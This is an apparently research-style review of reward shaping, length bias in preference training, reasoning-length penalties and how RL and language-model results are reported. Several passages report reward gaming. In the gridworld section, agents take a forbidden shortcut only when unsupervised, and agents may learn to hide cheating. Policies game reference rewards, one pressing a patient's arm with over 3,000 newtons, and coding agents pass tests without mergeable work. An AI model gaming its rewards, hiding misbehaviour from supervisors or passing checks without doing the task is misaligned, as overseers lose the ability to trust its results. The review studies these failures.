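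Critics say that constraints don't solve the problem, since a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that constraints will carry over better to new tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. That seems plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

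### How much of the improvement was length?

Training on human preferences tends to make language models write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They then grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and compared each group's average reward before and after training.

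| Dataset | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is the most striking but also the least reliable, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A second run with a stronger KL penalty produced more overlap in length, and the share was still only 15.1%. The Stack figure may be high partly because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

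Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and gave the highest reward at a fixed target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On RLCD, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model, with 64% against 63%.

The judges were language models and may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula won 56% with 118 tokens, so the training had also changed something other than length.

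With a length penalty, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, training worked and the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons with answers from training without the penalty. We can't say how much of this shortfall is due to worse answers and how much to judges who like long ones.

### Correcting the judge for length

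*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in evaluation. AlpacaEval scores a model by its win rate against a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo comparing the answers. The paper estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long, rather than subtracting a penalty for each word.

They first fit a statistical model to the judge's past decisions:

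probability of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The three terms stand for the model's quality, the difference in length, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The logistic function turns their sum into a probability, with a sum of zero giving 50%. The length term is then set to zero and the probability recalculated. If a model's only advantage were a length term of 0.6, for example, its win rate would fall from about 65% to 50%.

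To test the correction, they asked the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Uncorrected win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for the GPT-4 preview, which was also the baseline, but less well for the others. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by writing more, and the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo widened slightly, although it shrank in proportion to the score. Some of these differences may be fair, because a request for more detail can produce a more useful answer. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar weakness, with one model's corrected win rate varying between 23% and 29% when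 only the requested length changed.

The corrected ranking of models agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. But with so few models, Dubois and colleagues put the p-value of the improvement at 0.07.

A correction for length can create a new loophole. A developer could shorten a model's answers only on the instructions it handles badly. Short answers would then coincide with losses, and the correction would wrongly attribute those losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore restrain the length term slightly, so that the statistical model attributes poor results first to the quality of the model being tested.

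### Making reasoning models brief

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which takes a lot of compute. The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token from every answer, right or wrong. This can make guessing the best policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. A model that reasons for 8,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, while a model that guesses after 100 tokens and is right 5% of the time earns 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

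*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common alternative that penalizes length only when the answer is correct and gives every wrong answer zero. If right and wrong answers are equally long, reasoning now scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and guessing scores about 0.05. A length penalty only 15% higher would make guessing score higher again. The paper reports that naive mixtures of length and correctness rewards often make models perform worse.

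*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about a model that predicts queries. The model's reasoning may be short because the user's intent is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Rewarding an exact length is no better, since the model can reach it by repeating itself. The report concludes that brevity is valuable only when the query is good.

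Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compare several ways of shortening the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Helpfully, they give accuracy and length separately. These are averages over five sets of maths problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 8,283 |
| L1-Exact | 59.0% | 3,256 |
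| AdaptThink | 63.3% | 6,333 |
| Laser-D | 66.7% | 4,573 |
| SWAP, their own method | 66.8% | 4,072 |

L1-Exact saved about 5,000 tokens per problem but lost 5.2 percentage points of accuracy, so it improved the model only if saving a thousand tokens is worth more than about one point of accuracy. Most of the loss was on hard problems. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on MATH-500 but by 8.8 points on each of two sets from AIME, a difficult competition. Laser-D and SWAP used fewer tokens than the original model and were more accurate, so they improved it however much a token is worth.

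SWAP penalises only correct answers that are longer than the median correct answer the model gives to the same problem. If the median is 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens is 50% over the median and incurs a penalty of 0.5λ. SWAP splits this penalty among the reasoning steps, with most of it going to steps that did little to raise the probability of the correct answer. Harder problems have a higher threshold because their correct answers tend to be longer.

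SWAP's higher accuracy doesn't show that shorter reasoning makes a model better at maths. The training that shortened the reasoning also rewarded correct answers on 40,000 problems, and the original model in the table hadn't received that training. A fair test of the penalty would compare two models with the same extra training, one with the penalty and one without.

In *ATLAS* (2026), a model that reasons about images produced outputs that were 43.8% longer and no more accurate when it was trained without a length penalty. The training also gave a bonus for using certain special tokens and a penalty for using too many. Without the second penalty, the model used up to 18.7 of these tokens per output to collect the bonus, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 47.0%, so this penalty had limited the damage from the bonus.

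The strength of a penalty matters as much as its form. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength while keeping everything else fixed. With the strongest penalty, answers became much shorter, but performance improved little over the starting model. As the penalty got weaker, answers grew steadily longer, while performance first improved and then levelled off. The researchers chose a weight of 0.33, close to where the improvement stopped. They could find that point only because they plotted performance and length separately.

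### Side effects

A robot told to move a box shouldn't break a vase on the way, but nobody can list every such side effect in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* turns this problem into a small puzzle. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 on every time step, and a box blocks its way. It can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways, so that the box can be moved back.

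The visible reward ignores what happens to the box. A hidden performance function subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the puzzle, gives the totals:

| Route | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

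The two agents in the original experiments learned to ignore whether they could move the box back. An agent that takes the short route gains 2 in reward but loses 8 in performance. If the designer had known about the box, a penalty just over a fifth the size of the hidden one would have been enough to make the safe route the better one.

It is hard to write a penalty that works when the designer doesn't know what the agent might damage. Many proposals penalise the difference between the world after the agent has acted and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that such a penalty can lead an agent to avoid its task, or to finish the task and then undo the results.

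The medicine robot shows how both failures could happen. Suppose it earns 10 for delivering the medicine, and the delivery counts as 4 units of change to the world if the medicine is still there at the end. At λ = 1, leaving the medicine with the patient scores 6, but delivering it and then carrying it away scores 10, because the world ends up as if the robot had never come. If the robot can't take the medicine back and λ is 3, delivering it scores −2 and standing still scores 0. Taking the medicine back and standing still both look safe because their measured impact is zero, but both leave the patient without medicine.

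A test of side effects needs to measure both task performance and damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) measures both in a grid world of patterns that grow and change. Its baseline agents were good at their tasks but caused large side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used the same world to test AUP, a penalty on side effects. The paper scored damage by how far the green patterns at the end of an episode differed from what they would have become on their own. In one example, an agent without the penalty destroyed fragile green patterns on its way to the goal, while an agent with the penalty started from the same position and left them intact.

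That example is encouraging because the agent with the penalty preserved something that didn't affect the task reward. But an agent that never moved would get a perfect damage score if the patterns develop without randomness, so readers need to see the task reward as well.

### When nobody is watching

A penalty can also change behaviour only in the situations where it applies. In another puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can take a shortcut to the goal, but it loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time, so the hidden performance function subtracts 30 points for taking the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is present.

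Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. An evaluation run only under supervision would not have detected this. Similarly, when training penalises the visible signs of cheating, an agent may learn to hide the signs and keep cheating.

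## How should results from shaped training be reported?

The gap between shaped and unshaped return should be much easier to detect than misbehavior that occurs only when an agent is unsupervised, since a program can log both returns. Yet many researchers publish only one number, and some don't say which part of the reward measures the task and which part was added to guide learning.

### An audit of learned driving

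The most detailed evidence comes from Knox and colleagues' survey of self-driving research. They reviewed 19 publications from leading venues in robotics and machine learning and respected venues in autonomous driving. They studied 10 of these closely, and usually wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers.

They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers shaped the reward, and thought that two more arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the papers they studied closely. The table shows how many of those eight gave readers each kind of information:

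| What the paper did | Papers out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Separated the shaping terms from the task reward | 0 |
| Discussed policy invariance or a similar guarantee | 0 |
| Acknowledged that it used shaping | 2 |
| Discussed the harm that shaping did | 1 |
| Reported the return | 3 |

The paper that discussed harm was about a racing game. The cars didn't find the best trajectories, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track.

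None of the eight papers defined an unshaped task reward, so the three that reported a return can't have reported the unshaped return. Most of the eight compared their policies on other measures. Such measures may describe driving better than any return does, but they don't let a reader explain a bad result. If a car often crashes, the algorithm may have optimised the reward poorly, or it may have optimised a reward that penalised crashing too little.

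The audit's counts depend on judgements about what qualifies as shaping in a driving reward, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. The 10 papers they studied closely appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the counts don't describe current practice.

### A crash against a parked car

Anyone can test a reward function without training an agent by picking two outcomes that everybody would rank the same way and calculating which one earns the higher return. For example, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space.

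Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, compare a car that crashes with one that stays parked. The first car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 when it crashes, so its return is 3. The parked car's return is 0, so crashing earns a higher return than staying parked.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. The slides show how two of the seven worked. One awarded up to 1 per step for speed, with the full amount at 80 km/h, and deducted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset a crash. The other deducted 50 for either a collision or running out of time, so these penalties did not favor waiting over crashing.

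A reward function can rank single drives correctly and still accept too much risk. Suppose arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A car that arrives on 90% of its drives and crashes on the rest earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it beats the parked car. The two are equal when the probability p of arriving satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five arrivals for each crash. Knox and colleagues call this value of p the indifference point and convert it into a distance. Each crash happens halfway along the route, so the car covers 5.5 route lengths per crash. On a 10 km route, any car that crashes less than once every 55 km would be acceptable under this reward function.

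None of the nine published reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. (One of the nine came from the racing game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.)

These results describe the reward functions, not the cars trained on them. Under a faulty reward function, a safe arrival can still get a higher reward than crashing or staying parked, so a capable agent may still drive well. The fault matters when the agent must choose between taking a risk and giving up the trip.

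Researchers may keep collision penalties low because a car that is still learning crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest either starting from a better policy or writing the full penalty into the task reward and treating the lower one as temporary shaping. With the second approach, the designer can raise the training penalty to its full weight as the car improves, but scores should use the full penalty from the beginning.

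The audit's other, less mathematical checks include one for loopholes. A researcher takes a run with suspicious behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that designers had already removed them through tuning.

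They also advise designers to look for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, for example, counts the same dented door twice. An incomplete description is another warning sign. Only one of the 10 papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Without these details, a reader can't repeat the calculations above.

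### Two rewards, two returns

Knox and colleagues recommend defining the task reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return for each. In the slides, Knox says to first write an unshaped reward function that matches what people want, and only then, optionally, add shaping.

The same separation applies to discounting. In tasks with episodes, the standard view is that the problem itself has no discount, but nearly all the driving papers discounted future rewards because it helps current algorithms learn. With γ = 0.99, an arrival after 300 steps is worth only about 5% of an immediate one, which would make little sense as a way to evaluate a taxi. If the designer keeps two rewards, each can have its own discount factor.

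If the shaped return doesn't measure the task, why publish it at all? It helps researchers find out what went wrong. Suppose a trained car crashes often. They can take some careful drives by a person and score them with the training reward:

- If the person's drives earn more than the car's, the reward favours good driving and the algorithm has failed to find it. More training or a better algorithm may help.
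- If the car's drives earn more, the reward favours bad driving. Better optimisation could make the car worse.

We can't tell why an agent failed from its unshaped return alone. In the first example, Robot B failed to reach the goal but had a higher shaped return than Robot A (50 against 18), so the reward was at fault. Another robot might also fail but have a shaped return of only 6, because it hasn't learned to earn even the reward it trains on. Both failures have an unshaped return of 0.

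Knox suggests plotting the shaped and unshaped returns together over training, and calls the result an "overfit" plot. In machine learning, a model that overfits keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. A shaped return that rises while the unshaped return falls is a similar warning sign.

### Fitting a reward to an algorithm

Designers usually write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, then adjust the reward and try again. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

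The danger is that the designer fits the reward to one algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues tested this on a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and his co-authors had used to study optimal rewards. The true score was again the number of steps without hunger in a 200-step episode, and a thirsty agent still couldn't eat.

Each reward function in these experiments consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers tried nine values for each number and threw out combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained 10 agents on each with Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q-values. They repeated the training with different discount factors and with different learning rates (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates).

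One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, agents trained on it spent about 94,000 steps fed with a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 with one of 0.99. These figures are the midpoints of ranges based on 1,000 further runs at each setting, so chance can't explain the difference.

The researchers also ranked all 5,196 reward functions by true score under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the correlation was 0.07, so a reward function that beats another under the first setting has only about a 53% or 54% chance of beating it under the second.

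Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With 107 reward functions and four algorithms, five of the six correlations between pairs of algorithms lay between −0.08 and 0.13. The exception was 0.25, between PPO and a related algorithm, A2C. For those two algorithms, the best reward function was the true score with no shaping.

Some of this disagreement must be noise, because an average over 10 runs is imprecise, and imprecise scores make any two rankings look less alike. Comparing two batches of runs with identical settings would show how much of it is noise. The large differences that remained after many more runs are stronger evidence than the correlations.

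Overfitting a shaped reward to one algorithm can also make comparisons unfair. If a laboratory tunes a reward for its own algorithm and then uses it to train a rival's, the rival's may do worse because nobody tuned the reward for it. An ablation study, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters, has the same weakness. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, a drop in performance may show only that the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

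Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should define the reward function twice. One definition states the problem and stays fixed. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, which designers may tune like any other. Researchers can then give each algorithm in a comparison its own shaping, as long as they tune all the algorithms with similar effort and judge them on the same task reward. Knox and colleagues also accept trial and error for a separate shaping term, but they would allow changes to the task reward only when watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of what the task should measure.

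### Thirty designers and a small grid

The same paper reports a study of people designing rewards for this grid. The 30 participants, from four American research universities, were 1 postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. The paper calls them experts, but a participant could qualify by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth.

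Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. Booth and colleagues checked whether the best policy for each submitted reward was also the best for the true score. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 also passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) misdescribed the task in at least one layout.

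The researchers recorded what participants said as they worked, which helps explain the errors. Most (83%) set the four numbers by asking how good each state was. One participant ranked the states from best to worst: neither hungry nor thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and both hungry and thirsty. The resulting reward function gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy under it was to stay at the water and drink forever.

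That reward function fails because an agent adds up rewards over time, even though it looks sensible as a ranking of states. An agent that never risks the walk to the food can still accumulate a high total by receiving 0.3 at every step. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate, which is a good reason to calculate the return of a few complete episodes before training, as in the crash test.

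Overfitting was common too. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward function produced about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, an improved version of DQN, compared with about 1,000 for the one submitted.

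That percentage depends on a generous definition. A discarded reward function counted as clearly better if it gained 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of 4 steps per 200-step episode. Participants tried about four reward functions each, so a typical participant had three discarded functions, each tested with three algorithms, and therefore nine chances to meet the definition. Some of the 15 probably met it by luck. The finding that 16 reward functions misdescribed the task is more reliable because it doesn't depend on noisy training runs. Both findings come from a single small grid, and Booth and colleagues call for similar studies in other tasks.

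### Noisy scores and lucky winners

Sparse measures such as wins are noisy, so some researchers prefer to report the shaped return. If an agent truly wins 60% of its games, its measured win rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points over 100 games and half a point over 10,000. Testing usually takes much less compute than training, so the first remedy is to run more tests.

Rare failures are harder to measure. If a car completes 1,000 test drives without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 330 drives (at 95% confidence). Researchers may also want to count near misses, but they should report them as near misses instead of blending them into a score.

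The shaped return is not reliably less noisy than the unshaped return. With potential-based shaping and a fixed starting state, the two differ only by a constant, so they vary equally. With other shaping terms the shaped return may vary less, but it then measures something other than task performance. It is still useful for frequent checks during training, but claims about the finished agent should rest on the task measure.

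Test episodes also don't show how much an agent's performance depends on luck in training. Ten thousand games with one trained agent measure that agent very well, but another run of the same method may produce a much better or worse one. To compare methods, researchers have to repeat the training.

Another objection is that the unshaped measure becomes a target as soon as researchers use it to choose between agents. This is correct, and part of the resulting error can be calculated. Suppose a laboratory saves 20 versions of an agent, each with a true win rate of 60%, and tests each over 100 games. The best result among the 20 will be about 69% on average, so publishing it would overstate the agent's true win rate by about 9 percentage points through luck alone.

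The experiments with 107 reward functions contain a real example. In the first 10 runs, agents trained on one of these functions averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. The difference was so large that Booth and colleagues ran the comparison another 30 times. The midpoints of the new ranges are about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. DDQN was still far ahead, but the gap had shrunk by nearly half.

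Results used to select an agent or method can partly reflect luck, so the reported results should come from a separate set. This requires new test episodes for a single agent and new training runs for a method, a reward function or a group of settings. Fresh data remove the effect of lucky selection but not a flaw in the measure itself, because an agent that exploits the flaw will do so again in the new test.

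### Training on one score and reporting another

The DQN results on Atari are a good example of separate reporting. Researchers trained the agents on clipped rewards but scored them on the games' own points, which made it possible to see how clipping affected their play.

Clipped returns would be a much worse measure in tasks whose rewards differ more in size. Knox gives the example of a driving reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the goal. Clipping turns the collision into −1, so a car that crashes once for every arrival gets a total return of zero.

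OpenAI Five learned to play the team video game Dota 2 using a shaped reward that included points for events during a match, such as collecting gold. OpenAI judged it by whether it won, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Wins are also easy to interpret because, as Knox points out, if winning earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected return is the probability of winning. But the opponent has to come from outside the training run, because an agent that plays copies of itself wins half its games no matter how good it becomes.

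A third example is the entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic and related algorithms reward an agent for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choice of action is. The bonus encourages exploration, but unpredictability is not itself the goal, so researchers normally leave the bonus out of the test score. Including it can inflate the score substantially. An agent that chooses evenly between two actions has an entropy of about 0.69 per step, so with a weight of 0.1 it would collect about 69 points over 1,000 steps from the bonus alone.

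Researchers often also switch off the agent's random choices during testing. This is a separate decision from how to score the agent, because it changes what the agent does. An agent may do better without randomness, or it may get stuck where a random step would have freed it. Researchers should report whether they tested the agent with or without randomness.

### A proposed standard

In the August 2026 review of shaping methods that change during training, Bahrpeyma proposes nine criteria for reporting results. These four apply to almost any use of shaping:

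| What to report | What readers can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| A baseline trained without shaping | That the shaping caused the improvement |
| Performance on the task reward throughout training | That a rise in the shaped return means progress on the task |
| A test with a deliberately misleading shaping signal | That the method tolerates bad advice |
| The number of training runs and the spread of their results | That the difference is larger than chance variation |

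The baseline shows whether shaping helped. For PPO and A2C on the food-and-water grid, the true score was the best training reward, and a designer who never tried it would have credited the shaping for the agents' performance. Tracking the task reward throughout training matters because an agent can improve and then decline, as the language models trained on step scores did. A single measurement at the end can't show whether an earlier version was better.

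Training an agent with misleading advice can expose errors that helpful advice hides, as it did with dynamic potential-based advice. Researchers who make no claim about bad advice can reasonably skip this test.

To compare methods fairly, researchers should give each one a similar amount of tuning. They should also disclose implementation details that could break a theoretical guarantee, such as the potential used when an episode ends, and say whether the task is naturally sparse or was made sparse by removing rewards from an easier one. An artificially sparse task may keep a smooth structure that a learned potential can exploit, so success there may not carry over to naturally sparse tasks.

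For shaping that changes during training, Bahrpeyma asks for two more comparisons, one with the best fixed potential available and one with the same method after its updates have been frozen. Without them, readers can't rule out that an improvement comes from the content of the shaping signal rather than from its changes during training.

The criteria are one author's proposal. Bahrpeyma did not check how many published studies meet them, and describes such a check as a separate project. Meeting the criteria also costs money. Ten runs each with shaping, without shaping and with a misleading signal make 30 training runs, which is easy on a small grid but may be impossible for a large language model. A laboratory that can afford only one run can still publish both the shaped and unshaped returns and state that it trained only once.

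### A filled-in example

The table below applies these recommendations, using invented results, to the robot that starts 8 steps from its goal. The misleading signal is the same potential with its sign reversed, so it rewards the robot for moving away. The helpful shaping should again add exactly 8 to every return, so readers can use the last two rows to check that the program handled the endings correctly.

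| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 for reaching the goal, 0 otherwise |
| Shaping term | Change in potential, with the potential equal to minus the distance to the goal and zero when an episode ends |
| Discounting | None in training or in the scores |
| End of an episode | At the goal or after 100 steps |
| Tuning | 20 combinations of settings for each method |
| Policy tested | The last one from each run, without random actions |
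| Amount of testing | 10 new training runs per method, 1,000 episodes per run |
| Arrivals without shaping | 58% (single runs from 21% to 83%) |
| Arrivals with shaping | 94% (single runs from 88% to 98%) |
| Arrivals with misleading shaping | 37% (single runs from 5% to 70%) |
| Arrivals with shaping, during training | 31% after a quarter of training, 79% after half, 92% after three quarters |
| Unshaped return with shaping | 9.4 |
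| Shaped return with shaping | 17.4 |

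## What if the unshaped measure can be gamed as well?

The robot in that example has an unshaped return of 9.4 because it reaches the goal on 94% of its attempts, but this figure doesn't measure whether the patient got any medicine. Subtracting the shaping terms recovers only the task reward. If the task reward leaves something out, publishing the unshaped return won't reveal the problem, so the designer needs evidence from outside the reward function.

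### High scores for strange walking

Some researchers now let language models write reward functions. The model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several candidates as short programs. The system trains a policy on each candidate, measures how well the policies do and sends the results back to the model, which writes a new batch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems. In one round on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

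BIRD keeps the training reward separate from the measure used for evaluation, as Booth and colleagues recommend. Each simulated environment comes with a reward function written by its creators, called the reference reward, which BIRD doesn't show to the language model. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, the reference reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed (up to 1 metre per second) and low effort, but doesn't specify what a step should look like.

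On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the reference reward. Two of the paper's authors rated video clips of trained policies and judged all 9 unnatural. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The fault therefore lay in the reference reward, which is high for these movements whether they are learned or written by hand.

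Unnatural movement isn't always a failure. If a humanoid only has to cross a warehouse, its owner may not mind how it walks. A policy for Assistax, a set of tasks in which a robot arm helps a patient, failed in a way that clearly matters. It scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences.

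The raters scored 257 clips for how fully each policy completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
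| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations in the last two rows have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave lower scores than the benchmark because they didn't regard the movements as walking or crawling. On Assistax, they gave higher scores because the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. The benchmark had contact measurements, so its scores may have been more accurate than the raters'.

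These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both authors who knew the study's purpose. The 95% confidence interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. The raters didn't know which system had produced each clip. On the 24 clips that both saw, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The HumanoidBench finding doesn't depend on fine distinctions, though, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

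### Choosing by the designed reward

The same paper tested 30 design choices for these systems, and only four clearly helped. One was choosing between candidate reward functions by how often their policies succeeded at the task. Another was keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own designed reward during training, rather than the final one.

The system uses peak designed reward only to choose which version of an agent to keep, and all of those versions trained on the same reward function. This limits the apparent conflict with the advice to judge agents on the unshaped objective. The system still needs another signal to compare agents trained on different reward functions, because their returns aren't on a common scale. The method also relies on reward and task success rising together during the run. With the one-sided bonus from the two-robot example, it would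 keep whichever version was best at stepping back and forth.

The researchers judged each choice by its effect on benchmark scores in Meta-World and MuJoCo, so we don't know whether it would have improved the human ratings. They then combined several simple choices into two new systems, which ranked first and second on benchmark score over 21 tasks. Neither system achieved consistent success and natural movement on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

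### Code that passes the tests

Software tests are convenient for both evaluating a coding agent and rewarding it during training, since a computer can run them quickly and as often as necessary. When developers use the same kind of test for both, training gives the agent no reason to supply anything the tests don't check, and leaving it out doesn't lower the test score.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human judgement in two studies. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent couldn't see the tests, which came from the people who had originally done each task. On average, it passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into its project's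 main code.

Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. All 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had poor documentation and 3 had formatting or similar errors. One didn't do the task correctly, even though it had passed every test. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these 4 submissions, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to do one of the tasks from scratch. The agent had therefore done useful work, but less than a pass suggests. With so few submissions, the percentages are very uncertain. METR's own staff did the reviewing, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

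METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improves on most of this. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems, and 265 of those solutions had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know which solutions people had written.

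The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR treats this as the noise in human review and divides the acceptance rates of the AI solutions by 0.68. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers accept its solutions to 30%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 30/0.68, or about 44%, so the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16. Across the five models METR studied, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

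Not all of the gap is evidence that agents gamed the tests. Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, which an agent might fix if someone pointed it out. A human programmer normally gets that feedback and revises the work, but the agents had a single attempt, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. In other, more serious cases, the solution broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

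The study also gives some evidence on whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates widens as models improve. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is far too uncertain to show a widening gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of better models have been released since.

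### Tests that fail correct work

A good solution can also fail a test. METR asked its maintainers to review 31 solutions to 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found only one problem where a valid solution had failed. METR therefore counted every failed solution as one that maintainers would reject.

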